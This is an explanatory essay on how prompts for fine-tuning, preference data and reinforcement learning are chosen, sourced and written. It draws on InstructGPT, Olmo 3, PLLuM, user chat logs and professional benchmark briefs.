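# Selecting and designing human-written prompts for fine-tuning and preference data

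## What prompts do in fine-tuning and preference training

A large language model is first trained on an enormous body of documents to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The resulting model will continue any passage it receives, but it won't necessarily answer a question. It may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in documents. This example comes from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The book's subject is post-training, the second round of training needed to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

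A prompt is a request that a model has to answer, together with any attached text or earlier conversation. Annotators are the people developers pay or recruit to write prompts, write answers or judge answers. Post-training can use a prompt in three ways: an annotator answers it, an annotator compares two answers to it, or the model answers it and receives a score. OpenAI's InstructGPT combined all three in 2022.

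### One prompt, three uses

Take an ordinary request: "Write a note asking my neighbour to water my plants from Friday to Tuesday. Keep it under 60 words."

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an annotator writes the note herself, and training makes her note a more probable reply to that request. Let $x$ stand for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable numbers, and let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model, with those numbers, produces $y$ in reply to $x$. Let $D$ be the training set, here a set of prompts with their example answers. SFT looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

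$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the pairs in $D$. (*Select and Improve* (2026) uses a sum instead, which changes the scale but not the best $\theta$.) A model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of the whole note is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 and a token at 0.01 contributes −4.6, so the log-probability can rise most where the annotator wrote tokens to which the model gave a low probability.

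The prompt's own tokens do not appear in that sum. Trainers mask them, as the RLHF Book explains, so that the model learns to write notes rather than requests for notes. The prompt still matters in SFT because training raises $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of the answer $y$ given the prompt $x$. With a different prompt, the same forty-five words would teach the model something else, or something false.

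Now suppose the model writes two notes and the annotator only compares them. Both are equally friendly, but note A gives both days and note B leaves out Tuesday. She marks A as better, and the two notes with that label form a preference pair for the prompt. This is less work for her because, as Lambert argues in *Preference Data*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

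A single mark says little, so developers use many of them to train a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and marks is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength, $e^{r}$, and sets the chance that A wins equal to A's share of the total strength:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big).$$

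Here $A \succ B$ reads "A is preferred to B". Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,A)}$ gives the second form, in which $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model expects annotators to prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's own numbers, $\phi$, to make the recorded marks as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the answer marked as better and $y_l$ for the other, the reward model minimises

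$$L_{\text{pref}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when A is preferred and 1.31 when B is preferred. The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to the plant request doesn't change it. Preference pairs therefore don't directly show whether a good note to a neighbour should score higher than a good proof.

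Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the reward model's score with $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy of the model, usually the one training starts from, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is otherwise the same, as Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) set out in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*. DPO still requires prompts with pairs of answers.

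In the third use, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the note and something scores it. $D$ now holds prompts alone, and training maximises expected reward, which *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) gives as

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)].$$

The inner average is over the answers the model itself would give to a prompt, and the outer average is over the prompts. If the score is 1 for a note under 60 words and 0 otherwise, and six of eight notes are under the limit, the plant request contributes about 0.75. A program can count the words, which makes this score a verifiable reward. To score whether the note is charming, developers can use a reward model or a language model acting as judge, perhaps with a rubric (a list of criteria written for that prompt). Developers combine these sources.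 *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that Apple trained its 2025 models with rule-based scores on maths prompts and reward-model scores on general text and image prompts.

RL resembles SFT more than is obvious from their formulas. When scores are 0 or 1, each RL training step raises the log-probability of the answers that scored 1, just as SFT raises the log-probability of its example answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats SFT as a special case of RL in which only an exact copy of the example answer earns a reward. In RL the model generates the answers itself, but the prompts come from outside the model in both cases.

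### What the choice of prompts decides

Since each objective is an average over $D$, it splits by topic. If a share $w_k$ of the prompts belongs to topic $k$, then

$$J(\theta) = \sum_k w_k\, J_k(\theta),$$

where $J_k$ is the same average over topic $k$ alone. A topic with a share of zero has no term. The model may still get better at it by transfer from the others, but nothing in the objective asks for that.

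*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much scores changed with the training mix. It compares a baseline model trained on 100,000 reasoning examples with variants trained on the same examples plus up to 100,000 more of one kind. Adding prompts with explicit constraints on the answer, such as a word limit, raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether models follow such constraints, from 35.7 to 70.4. The maths score barely changed (74.6 and 74.5), and one of two coding scores fell from 35.4 to 25.0. Adding ordinary chat conversations instead roughly doubled the score on a chat benchmark, from 19.0 to 38.5. Every addition also brought new answers and more training, so the gains can't be attributed to the prompts alone. Still, the gains were largest where the added prompts resembled the test.

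The same reasoning applies to reward models. Training fits a reward model's scores to the prompts in its own $D$, so its scores on other prompts are extrapolations. How much accuracy drops on unfamiliar data seems to vary a good deal. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which a reward model agreed with the correct preference 72.3% of the time on familiar material. Agreement fell only slightly, to 70.29%, when the prompts were translated into other languages, and further, to 65.69%, when some words of the answers were replaced with random ones. For reward models that judge text and images together, *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found a much wider gap, with average accuracy of 91.4% on data like the training set and 68.1% on other datasets. One of those models scored 100% on data like its training set and 47.8%, which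 is below chance, on another dataset. Whole datasets differ in their answers and labels as well as their prompts, so the wider gap is an upper limit on the effect that unfamiliar prompts alone might have.

In RL, the prompts used to train the reward model need to cover the kinds of prompts the language model is trained on. Where they don't, training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates.

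### Prompt, answer and label

A preference pair has three components, and each can be good or bad on its own. Kim and colleagues write the process that generates the data as a product:

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, c) = \mu(x)\;\pi(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi(y_2 \mid x)\;p(c \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

Someone draws a prompt from a pool $\mu$, a model $\pi$ gives two answers, and a label $c$ records which answer the judge preferred. The prompt, the answers or the label can be flawed even when the other two are sound. The plant request is a reasonable prompt even if the model's notes are bad. If both notes are fine, the label may still be wrong because a hurried annotator picked the one that leaves out Tuesday. The prompt may also be one that nobody would send, even if the answers and label are faultless.

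Kim and colleagues argue that labels are the lasting source of uncertainty, because people keep disagreeing with one another and with themselves. They say uncertainty about prompts and answers shrinks as data accumulates, because developers control the process that produces them. They seem right about labels but too optimistic about prompts. Collecting more prompts from a pool that contains no Swahili will not add any Swahili. And a leading example of label noise in their paper is the instruction to "prioritize older individuals", which doesn't specify how old or at whose expense. The disagreement in the labels starts with that vague wording, and a better-written prompt would remove some of it.

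What counts as a good answer also depends on how it will be used. SFT trains a model to copy the answer, including any errors in it. In a preference pair, the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, and Lambert notes that a model can learn from a comparison even when both answers are wrong. *Olmo 3* reports that further SFT on answers from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, made the Olmo model worse. The developers then paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from a tiny model, Qwen3 0.6B, and trained on these pairs with DPO. The larger Olmo model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 66.2 to 70.7.

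*Olmo 3* concludes that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues instead that the quality of the better answer limits how well the trained model can perform, and that once the gap is wide enough, making the worse answer even worse adds little. The Olmo result can't settle the disagreement because its pairs had both a high-quality better answer and a wide gap.

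### Why the three uses want different prompts

A person or model must be able to answer an SFT prompt well. The model being trained can fail the prompt every time, because the example gives it a good answer to learn from. The RLHF Book recommends prompts that resemble the tasks the model will be used for, and puts the useful number at around a million, with quickly diminishing returns after that.

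A prompt used for comparison has to produce answers that differ in a way a judge can see. If the prompt is "What is the capital of France?", a competent model answers "Paris" both times and the label is random. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranked prompts by how much the predicted preference varied across pairs of answers, and found that training on the top-ranked prompts worked as well as or better than training on a random selection.

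RL adds two demands. The prompt must come with a means of scoring, so that a coding problem without tests is of little use however well somebody wrote it. And the model must succeed at it sometimes. *Olmo 3* measures each answer's reward against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = r(x,y_i) - \tfrac{1}{G}\textstyle\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x,y_j),$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and a positive $A_i$ makes answer $i$ more likely in future. If two answers in eight succeed, those two get +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The developers of the smaller Olmo model therefore had it try each candidate prompt eight times and threw out those with a pass rate above 62.5%. A prompt that is excellent for SFT, common and easy to answer well, may be worthless by this test a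 few weeks later.

The sizes of the Olmo sets reflect these demands. The SFT set has about 2.27 million examples, many of which repeat a prompt with a different answer, while the preference set has 200,000 prompts and the RL set about 105,000. It is less clear whether the sets should overlap. Most of the Olmo preference prompts came from a pool that the developers had assembled for SFT. By contrast, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes an RL set of 1.25 million prompts that includes no SFT prompts, and gives better generalisation as the reason.

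### Where human effort now goes

Early post-training relied on careful human answers to a set of prompts. Lambert, who has commissioned such data, writes that today, apart from preference data, humans mainly generate prompts, "which dictate the training distribution of topics for the model", or challenging tasks at the frontier of model performance. This is a practitioner's judgement, and he gives no figures for it. He also says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown outside the companies that build them.

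The open recipes fit his account fairly well. *Olmo 3* used other language models to write most of its SFT answers and both answers in each preference pair, and labelled the stronger model's answer as the preferred one. Many of its prompts also come from language models, but others are messages that real users typed to chatbots or requests that volunteers wrote. Even the 1.25 million RL prompts in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, a set built "entirely without the involvement of human annotators", include some from real users of online chat platforms.

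## Where prompts come from: users, annotators and existing texts

Developers pay people to write prompts, collect what users have already typed to a model, turn existing datasets into requests, or have a language model generate prompts. In *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) call prompts "organic" if people wrote them, "converted" if they were derived from existing datasets, and "synthetic" if a language model generated them. "Organic" groups paid annotators with ordinary users, even though the two write quite different prompts. This difference was already visible in the data behind InstructGPT in 2022.

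### InstructGPT's prompts

OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model that continued text, and GPT-3's users seldom typed instructions to it. OpenAI therefore had few prompts of the kind it needed, and asked its annotators, a team of about 40 contractors, to write three kinds:

- Plain prompts were any task the annotator could think of. OpenAI asked only that the tasks be varied.
- Few-shot prompts were an instruction with several example queries and answers, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked positive or negative.
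- User-based prompts matched uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI offered an early InstructGPT model in the Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and collected the prompts customers typed there. It removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most about 200 from any one organisation (its descriptions differ on whether the limit applied to organisations or to user IDs). It also divided the prompts into training, validation and test sets by organisation. A shoe company may send the same request for an advertisement hundreds of times, changing only the shoe. A random division would put near-copies in both the training and test sets, and a model could then do well on the test by memorising them.

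The training prompts for the three stages came from these sources:

| Training stage | Annotators' prompts | Users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| RL | 0 | 31,144 |

The figure of 11,295 overstates how much the annotators wrote. Suppose one of them writes an instruction $I$ with $K$ example pairs, $(q_1,a_1)$ to $(q_K,a_K)$. OpenAI turned this into $K$ training items, of which item $k$ is

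$$x_k = \big(I,\ \{(q_j,a_j)\}_{j\neq k},\ q_k\big), \qquad y_k = a_k.$$

The prompt contains the instruction, the other $K-1$ pairs as worked examples, and one query without its answer, which the model learns to supply. Each pair serves as the query once, so an instruction with five tweets becomes five training items that share nearly all their text. If every item had come from a set of five, the annotators would have written 2,259 instructions. OpenAI's counts don't separate few-shot items from plain ones, so the actual number of instructions is unknown.

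The lengths of the annotators' prompts and answers in the SFT data suggest that few-shot items were common. The median prompt was 324 tokens and the median answer was 18, compared with 67 and 39 for users' prompts. A few-shot prompt that lists labeled tweets, for example, would be long, but its answer could be just "Positive".

OpenAI's contractors also sorted a set of the users' prompts by type. Requests to generate new text, such as a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%. The rest were open questions (12.4%), brainstorming (11.2%), chat (8.4%), rewriting (6.6%), summarising (4.2%), classification (3.5%), questions about a supplied text (2.6%), extracting items from a text (1.9%) and other prompts (3.5%). At least 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

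The annotators' prompts differed from the users' in subject as well as length. OpenAI's contractors marked 0.9% of the SFT training prompts as sensitive, against 6.9% of those for the reward model. Annotators had supplied 89% of the SFT set and users 80% of the reward-model set. These figures are rough because the contractors labelled only some of the prompts and the labels changed during the project. Still, the gap is large, plausibly because people inventing tasks at work seldom write about sex or violence.

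Annotators who answer users' prompts have to guess what the users wanted, and OpenAI's contractors marked 7.9% of the training prompts for InstructGPT's reward model as ambiguous. Some kinds of question are also rare in users' prompts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. OpenAI suspected that few of its training prompts contained a false premise, and thought that people could write such prompts to fill the gap.

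### Later hand-written collections

Several groups copied the hand-written part of this method and published the results. In 2023, Databricks released Dolly, a set of 15,011 prompts and answers that people wrote following InstructGPT's approach. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project from the same year, was larger. Its second version has 128,575 entries, according to Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. Hugging Face's No Robots, also from 2023, is another hand-written set.

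The Polish project PLLuM gives a better idea of how much work such writing takes. It hired more than 50 annotators on employment contracts, all of them university graduates, and trained new ones for four weeks. They produced 47,295 organic instructions, or fewer than 950 per annotator, each a prompt with its answer or a longer dialogue. They adapted several thousand of these from existing open datasets, and many of those were simplistic or wrong and needed correcting.

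Careful planning doesn't guarantee that a collection resembles real use. Knowledge questions make up 43% of PLLuM's organic instructions, and requests to generate text make up 25%. Among InstructGPT's users, generation accounted for 45.6% of prompts and the two question categories together for 15%. The languages, years and category definitions differ, so the exact numbers aren't directly comparable. But annotators may favour knowledge questions because they are quick to think up and their answers are easy to check.

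### User logs

Logs of real conversations avoid that pull, and they are much larger. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations between people and 25 different models, and WildChat contains about a million between people and ChatGPT. Developers can discard the old answers and have a stronger model write new ones, so the logs are useful mainly for their prompts.

A million conversations yield far fewer usable prompts. Ma and colleagues took the opening request from each LMSYS conversation. Dropping the conversations flagged as toxic left 732,392 requests, and removing duplicates cut that by 38%, to 453,889. Some of the repeats in WildChat come from automated programs that send many near-identical requests, for instance to generate images or label data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes grouping the prompts by their first 100 characters and keeping at most five from each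 group, much as OpenAI did in 2022. *Olmo 3* also describes sorting WildChat by topic and cutting back plain greetings and requests for images, which its model can't produce. Its developers thought the model behaved better afterwards, based on trying it by hand.

Logs also depend on the consent of the people in them. Whenever someone used an InstructGPT model in the Playground, OpenAI displayed an alert that it might train on their prompts. It excluded prompts from customers who had built its models into their own products, and it filtered personal details from the training prompts. WildChat's users opted in, according to *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026). In both cases only the person typing agreed. OpenAI's examples of typical prompts include an email that needs a reply and a customer-service chat to summarise, and the other people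 in such texts saw no alert. Missing consent matters more when the logs are published, since nobody can recall a dataset that others have downloaded. Asking for consent probably also affects which topics the logs cover, because people with a medical or legal worry have more reason than most to keep their conversations out.

It used to be hard for outsiders to find out which of these sources a model had been trained on. Pęzik and colleagues examined twelve open-weight models and found that the full instruction data was available for two, Dolly and OLMo, and a starting set for a third.

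Some open projects now disclose much more. NVIDIA published a collection of SFT and RL data with its model *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the paper on another NVIDIA model, reports 4.6 million chat samples with prompts from LMSYS and WildChat. The two logs, as first published, had fewer than half that many conversations, so many of the samples probably share a prompt or a conversation, as InstructGPT's few-shot items shared an instruction. NVIDIA also trained this model on about 700,000 conversations in which one copy of a language model played the user and another played the assistant.

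Disclosing prompt sources lets other researchers reuse a training recipe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the SFT and DPO stages of Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 that answers without first writing out its reasoning, and reproduces the list of sources. Of about 2.1 million SFT examples, 302,406 have prompts from WildChat's chat log, about 42 times as many as the 7,132 with prompts from OpenAssistant's volunteers.

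### Converted and synthetic prompts

Conversion starts with labelled data. PLLuM, for example, used a database of books to fill the template "Who authored the book {title}?" It also took sentences from a collection marked up for grammar, sometimes added an error, and asked for a correction. The data already contains the answers, so conversion takes little work and the answers are usually reliable.

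The drawback is repetition. Natural Instructions, an early collection described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), has 193,000 items but only 61 tasks, or about 3,200 items for each set of instructions. Pęzik and colleagues warn that such data makes a model less versatile in conversation, and they normally took no more than 1,000 items from any one resource. Even with that limit, their PLLuM training set has 33,789 converted instructions, compared with 38,106 organic and 5,679 synthetic ones.

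Converted prompts also lean towards tasks that are easy to score. OpenAI made this point about FLAN, a large converted collection, after its annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time over those of a GPT-3 model trained on FLAN. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in such collections, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's users wanted. The 78% doesn't measure the effect of the training prompts alone, because InstructGPT also had preference training and the test prompts came from OpenAI's own users.

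Synthetic prompts can cover any topic that a developer thinks to ask for, and they need little human work. A common method is to show a model a few existing prompts and ask for another. Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, started with 5,000 prompts, showed a model three to five at a time, and generated 100 million new ones. Common requests, such as a plan for a three-day trip to Seattle, were overrepresented, while long or specialised ones, such as a medical question with symptoms and laboratory results, were scarce. To correct this, the researchers grouped similar prompts into a million clusters. For each round of training, they picked 50,000 clusters and took one prompt from each, so a cluster of thousands of travel plans counted no more than one with a few medical questions. This sampling helps only with kinds of requests that the model has produced at least occasionally.

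PLLuM's developers kept their share of synthetic data small because the licences of many models forbid using their output to train other models, and because a model trained on such output can inherit biases from it. They also noticed English habits in synthetic Polish. An email in the style of GPT-4 opened with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which no Pole would write. Fewer than 100 hand-written email instructions were enough to teach their own model the Polish conventions. This is good evidence for having people write the answers, but weaker evidence for having them write the prompts, because the faulty sentence was in the answer and GPT-4 would have written it even if a person had written the request.

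Translation is another cheap way to widen coverage. Ma and colleagues machine-translated their LMSYS prompts and had models answer them in Japanese. All five models trained on the result followed Japanese instructions better but remained weak on questions about Japanese culture. PLLuM found a similar limit with prompts written by Polish annotators. Fine-tuning the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the corpus gave a score of 38.67 on a test of Polish language and culture, below the 47.83 of Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Further pre-training on Polish text before the fine-tuning raised the score to 65.17. Fine-tuning on prompts in a language can teach a model to respond in that language, but it apparently adds little cultural knowledge.

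### How synthetic prompts differ from real ones

Two studies from 2026 compared real and synthetic questions to systems that look up documents before answering. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) examined a university's system, where synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and real ones 6.8. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the real questions and 8.3% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic questions drew on 165 different documents and the real ones on 53, and a quarter of the answerable real questions relied on the academic calendar. The synthetic set gave too little weight to questions about when things happen, which is mostly what students want to know.

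*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 real Danish queries with three synthetic sets of the same size. The real queries averaged 7.0 words, and only 21.0% were well-formed sentences. Two of the synthetic sets averaged 14.4 and 21.5 words. The third, which consisted of keywords, averaged 6.5 words, but most of its queries had between four and seven. Single words made up only 0.2% of that set, compared with 8.8% of the real queries. People type more tersely into a search box than to a chatbot, so these lengths don't carry over to chat prompts, but synthetic chat prompts can probably also match the average length of real ones without matching the spread.

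Reading the prompts one by one is unlikely to reveal such differences. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), people ranked three prompts on political topics (one real, one model-written and one built from a template) by how likely a human was to have written each. Real prompts ranked first 39.2% of the time, model-written ones 36.1% and templated ones 24.7%. Language models doing the same ranking put model-written prompts ahead of real ones, which is a reason not to let a model decide whether a synthetic prompt looks natural. The low rank of templated prompts counts against converted prompts, because developers make many of those from templates.

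Whole conversations are harder to compare, because two people who want the same thing will go about it differently. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) gives a simulated user the goal of a real WildChat user and measures how far the two sets of conversations diverge. To account for this variation between people, it then measures the divergence between real users with similar goals and treats that as the lowest gap a simulator could be expected to reach. Conversations like the 700,000 in Nemotron-Cascade 2 would need a similar test before anyone could call them realistic.

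### Does training on real prompts work better?

A difference between prompts needn't matter for training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, tested whether it does. They built one set of preference pairs from LMSYS prompts and another from synthetic prompts. In both cases the same small Llama model wrote the answers and the same reward model chose between them. They trained the Llama model on each set and counted how often the reward model preferred the new answers to those from before the training:

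| Test prompts | Trained on LMSYS prompts | Trained on synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, validation | 71.9% ± 2.0 | 69.6% ± 0.8 |
| LMSYS, test | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 67.3% ± 1.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 71.6% ± 2.0 | 73.3% ± 1.1 |

Real prompts gave better results than synthetic ones on both sets of LMSYS prompts, but those tests favour real prompts because the test and training prompts came from the same log. Synthetic prompts could help there only if what the model learned from them transferred to LMSYS prompts. Sun and colleagues also used the LMSYS validation prompts to decide when to stop training, so the AlpacaEval results come from models picked for their performance on LMSYS.

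The synthetic prompts did better on AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark. The margins of error overlap there, as they do for the validation prompts, but the synthetic prompts have a clear lead on AlpacaEval in the reward model's average score. Both runs also started from a model already trained on 100,000 LMSYS prompts, so even the synthetic run had some exposure to real prompts. The result supports training on prompts that resemble the expected use, but it doesn't show that real prompts are better in general.

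Ma and colleagues have stronger evidence for real prompts, because they tested on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that doesn't come from the LMSYS log. They compared human prompts with those in Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets. Magpie's prompts come from a chat model that is given only the marker that opens a user's turn and continues the text with a user's request. With the same model writing the answers for both sets and 49,052 examples in each, a Llama model trained on the human prompts scored 6.20 out of 10 and one trained on Magpie's scored 5.61. With a different model writing the answers and 200,000 examples, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

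Ma and colleagues attribute these gaps to the prompts alone. That is a little too strong, because they shrank their own set by keeping the examples with the best-rated answers. For the smaller comparison they kept about one in nine, and if Magpie's makers selected less strictly, selection explains part of the lead. OLMo 2, one of the four models they trained in their main experiment, was also an exception. It did better overall with a Magpie set that contained longer conversations, although the human prompts still gave it better first replies.

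The answers made a bigger difference than the source of the prompts. When Ma and colleagues trained the Llama model on LMSYS prompts with the best of the original 2023 answers, it scored 4.15. With new answers from a much stronger model, it scored 6.82. An old log of prompts can therefore stay useful for years if people still ask for the same things.

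## What annotators are told to write

Prompt writers work from a brief that specifies what kinds of requests to write, for whom, how hard to make them and what rules to follow. Each rule is meant to prevent some kind of bad prompt, but most rules also exclude some prompts that real users would send. Developers rarely publish the briefs behind their training data. Briefs for test sets are easier to find, and *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts. It describes a set of 1,346 professional tasks in finance, law, healthcare, education and other fields, which ByteDance built to test models rather than train them.

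ByteDance required its experts to pass an exam in their field and complete a trial piece of work. It then taught them to distinguish exam questions, which have a single right answer that can be recalled or looked up, from professional tasks, which are open-ended and resemble everyday work. Each expert could submit at most three prompts. Every prompt had to describe the work scenario, the background material or knowledge needed, and what the model should produce and in what form. The expert also had to supply a reference answer.

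The training may not have fully worked. In one published example, a senior analyst at a credit-rating agency has to compare two defence companies, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, for the agency's rating committee. The prompt asks for each company's ratio of new orders to sales, and then asks what a ratio above or below 1.0 means. That last question belongs in an exam rather than a professional task, because a rating committee already knows that a ratio above 1.0 means orders are arriving faster than the company fills them.

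A test is most useful when models often fail it, and ByteDance asked for tasks with a low expected pass rate. A brief for training data would also need to ask for ordinary requests. But the scenario, background and deliverable matter just as much in training, because without them it's hard to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### A vague request in four edits

"Write a business plan" is the kind of prompt people invent when their only instruction is to write something about business. The first edit adds a person and a purpose:

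> I repair bicycles for a living and want to start selling refurbished ones too. Write a business plan I can take to my bank.

Without these, any standard template would be a fair answer, and an annotator comparing two templates could judge them on little but style. A brief can encourage writers to include them by describing a situation in which somebody would make the request. For *ProfBench*, an NVIDIA test set of 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked experts for work they might give to a junior colleague. The experts also had to explain briefly how they came up with each prompt. The junior-colleague rule keeps out quiz questions, because nobody delegates those, but it also keeps out requests from people who aren't experts, such as the bicycle repairer. In ProfBench's finance example, someone assessing a new unit for an investment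 bank asks about securitisation without needing the word explained.

The second edit supplies the facts:

> I'd rent the unit next door for £700 a month. Old bikes cost me about £60 each, I'd spend £40 on parts, and they sell for £180. I should sell 16 a month, but only 8 a month from November to February. The bank is offering £11,000 over three years, at £350 a month.

A model without these figures has to invent them, and then nobody can tell whether the plan suits this shop. For professional tasks, the most realistic context is often confidential. Wang and colleagues banned documents that weren't publicly available, but let writers search the internet for supporting material. The ban prevents leaks and lets other people check the answers. It also makes writers more likely to choose subjects that are well documented in public, such as a vaccine charity's bond issues, and less likely to choose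 work that depends on a firm's own files.

Some data companies get round this by inventing the files. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes the practice at Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Mercor has teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants role-play an office and write a hundred or more documents for it. One team played a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then writes prompts that draw on the documents. This puts nobody's secrets at risk, but documents written in several 16-hour days probably lack the outdated and contradictory material that builds up in a real office.

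The third edit says what to hand over:

> Keep it to two pages, plus a month-by-month cash forecast for the first year. The loan officer knows nothing about bikes.

Annotators can agree on whether a plan fits on two pages, even if they might disagree about how long a good plan should be. But it is easy to add too many requirements of this kind. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta test of how well models follow instructions. Each prompt in its single-turn category had to contain at least six requirements, covering things such as tone, format, length, spelling and what to avoid. This minimum rules out prompts that are too easy, but a writer who has thought of four sensible requirements must invent two more, and may end up with a request that nobody would make.

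The fourth edit makes the task harder:

> I'm opening on 1 October.

The shop makes £80 on each bike after paying for the bike and parts. Selling sixteen bikes a month brings in £1,280, which leaves £230 after the rent and the loan. Selling eight brings in £640, which is £410 too little. If the shop opens in October, it is £1,410 down by the end of February. If it opens in March, it builds up £1,840 before the bad months begin. Either way, it ends its first year £200 ahead, before the owner takes any pay. A model that only arranges the figures under headings will miss all this. The prompt leaves out the question of whether October is a good month to open, because an owner who knew to ask it would already suspect the answer.

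Here the difficulty comes from the job itself. A writer could also have made the prompt hard by demanding a plan without the letter "e", or by asking about an obscure tax rule, and a brief that says only "make it difficult" invites both. (Some briefs go further and require prompts that a particular model fails.)

The finished prompt is much better for judging answers, but many people would still type the first version. He and his colleagues told their vendor, the data company Surge, to avoid prompts with ambiguous intentions. That makes sense for a test of instruction following, because no one can mark an answer to an unclear instruction. In a training set, the same rule would give a model no practice at answering a vague request with a question such as "What kind of business?", which is often the best reply. A training brief could state that some prompts should be vague, so that reviewers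 don't correct them.

### Categories, quotas and caps

If writers choose their own tasks, they tend to choose the ones that are quick or pleasant to write. *HelpSteer* (2023), the paper on an early NVIDIA preference dataset, found that OpenAssistant's volunteer-written data had few prompts for rewriting, summarising, classifying, extracting items from a text or answering questions about a text. These prompts usually come with a reference text, and the paper suggests that volunteers found the longer, more complex prompts less appealing. NVIDIA therefore collected prompts in those five categories and three others. The data company Scale AI supplied about half of the 10,459 prompts, and templates generated the rest.

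Assigning categories can make scarce types of prompt too common. The five scarce types made up 18.8% of the prompts that InstructGPT's users sent. A brief that divided prompts equally among HelpSteer's eight categories would raise their share to 62.5%. That may be right if the model is weak at those types, but the prompts would no longer resemble what those users asked for.

A brief can also require each prompt to fit one category. He et al. did this, and told writers to avoid overlap with other abilities such as factual accuracy. When a model fails such a prompt, the developers know which ability fell short. But ordinary requests rarely depend on only one ability. The bicycle plan calls for arithmetic, business judgement and plain writing, and a model might manage each separately but fail to adjust its advice to fit the arithmetic.

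Caps on how much one person can contribute keep a few fast writers from filling a dataset with their own interests and turns of phrase. ProfBench allowed up to five tasks per person, and 38 people wrote its 80 tasks, or about two each. XpertBench's limit of three means that at least 449 experts contributed. Caps that tight suit small test sets, but under a limit of three, PLLuM would have needed more than 15,700 annotators instead of just over 50. Large training sets need a looser cap, perhaps as a share of each topic, and somebody to check each writer's work for repetition.

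### Length, turns and wording

A minimum length stops writers from submitting one-line prompts, but it also encourages them to pad. The right length depends on the subject. In XpertBench the average education prompt is 2.6 times as long as the average healthcare prompt, so one minimum for both would either do nothing in education or inflate the healthcare prompts. Specifying what information a prompt must contain seems better than setting a minimum length.

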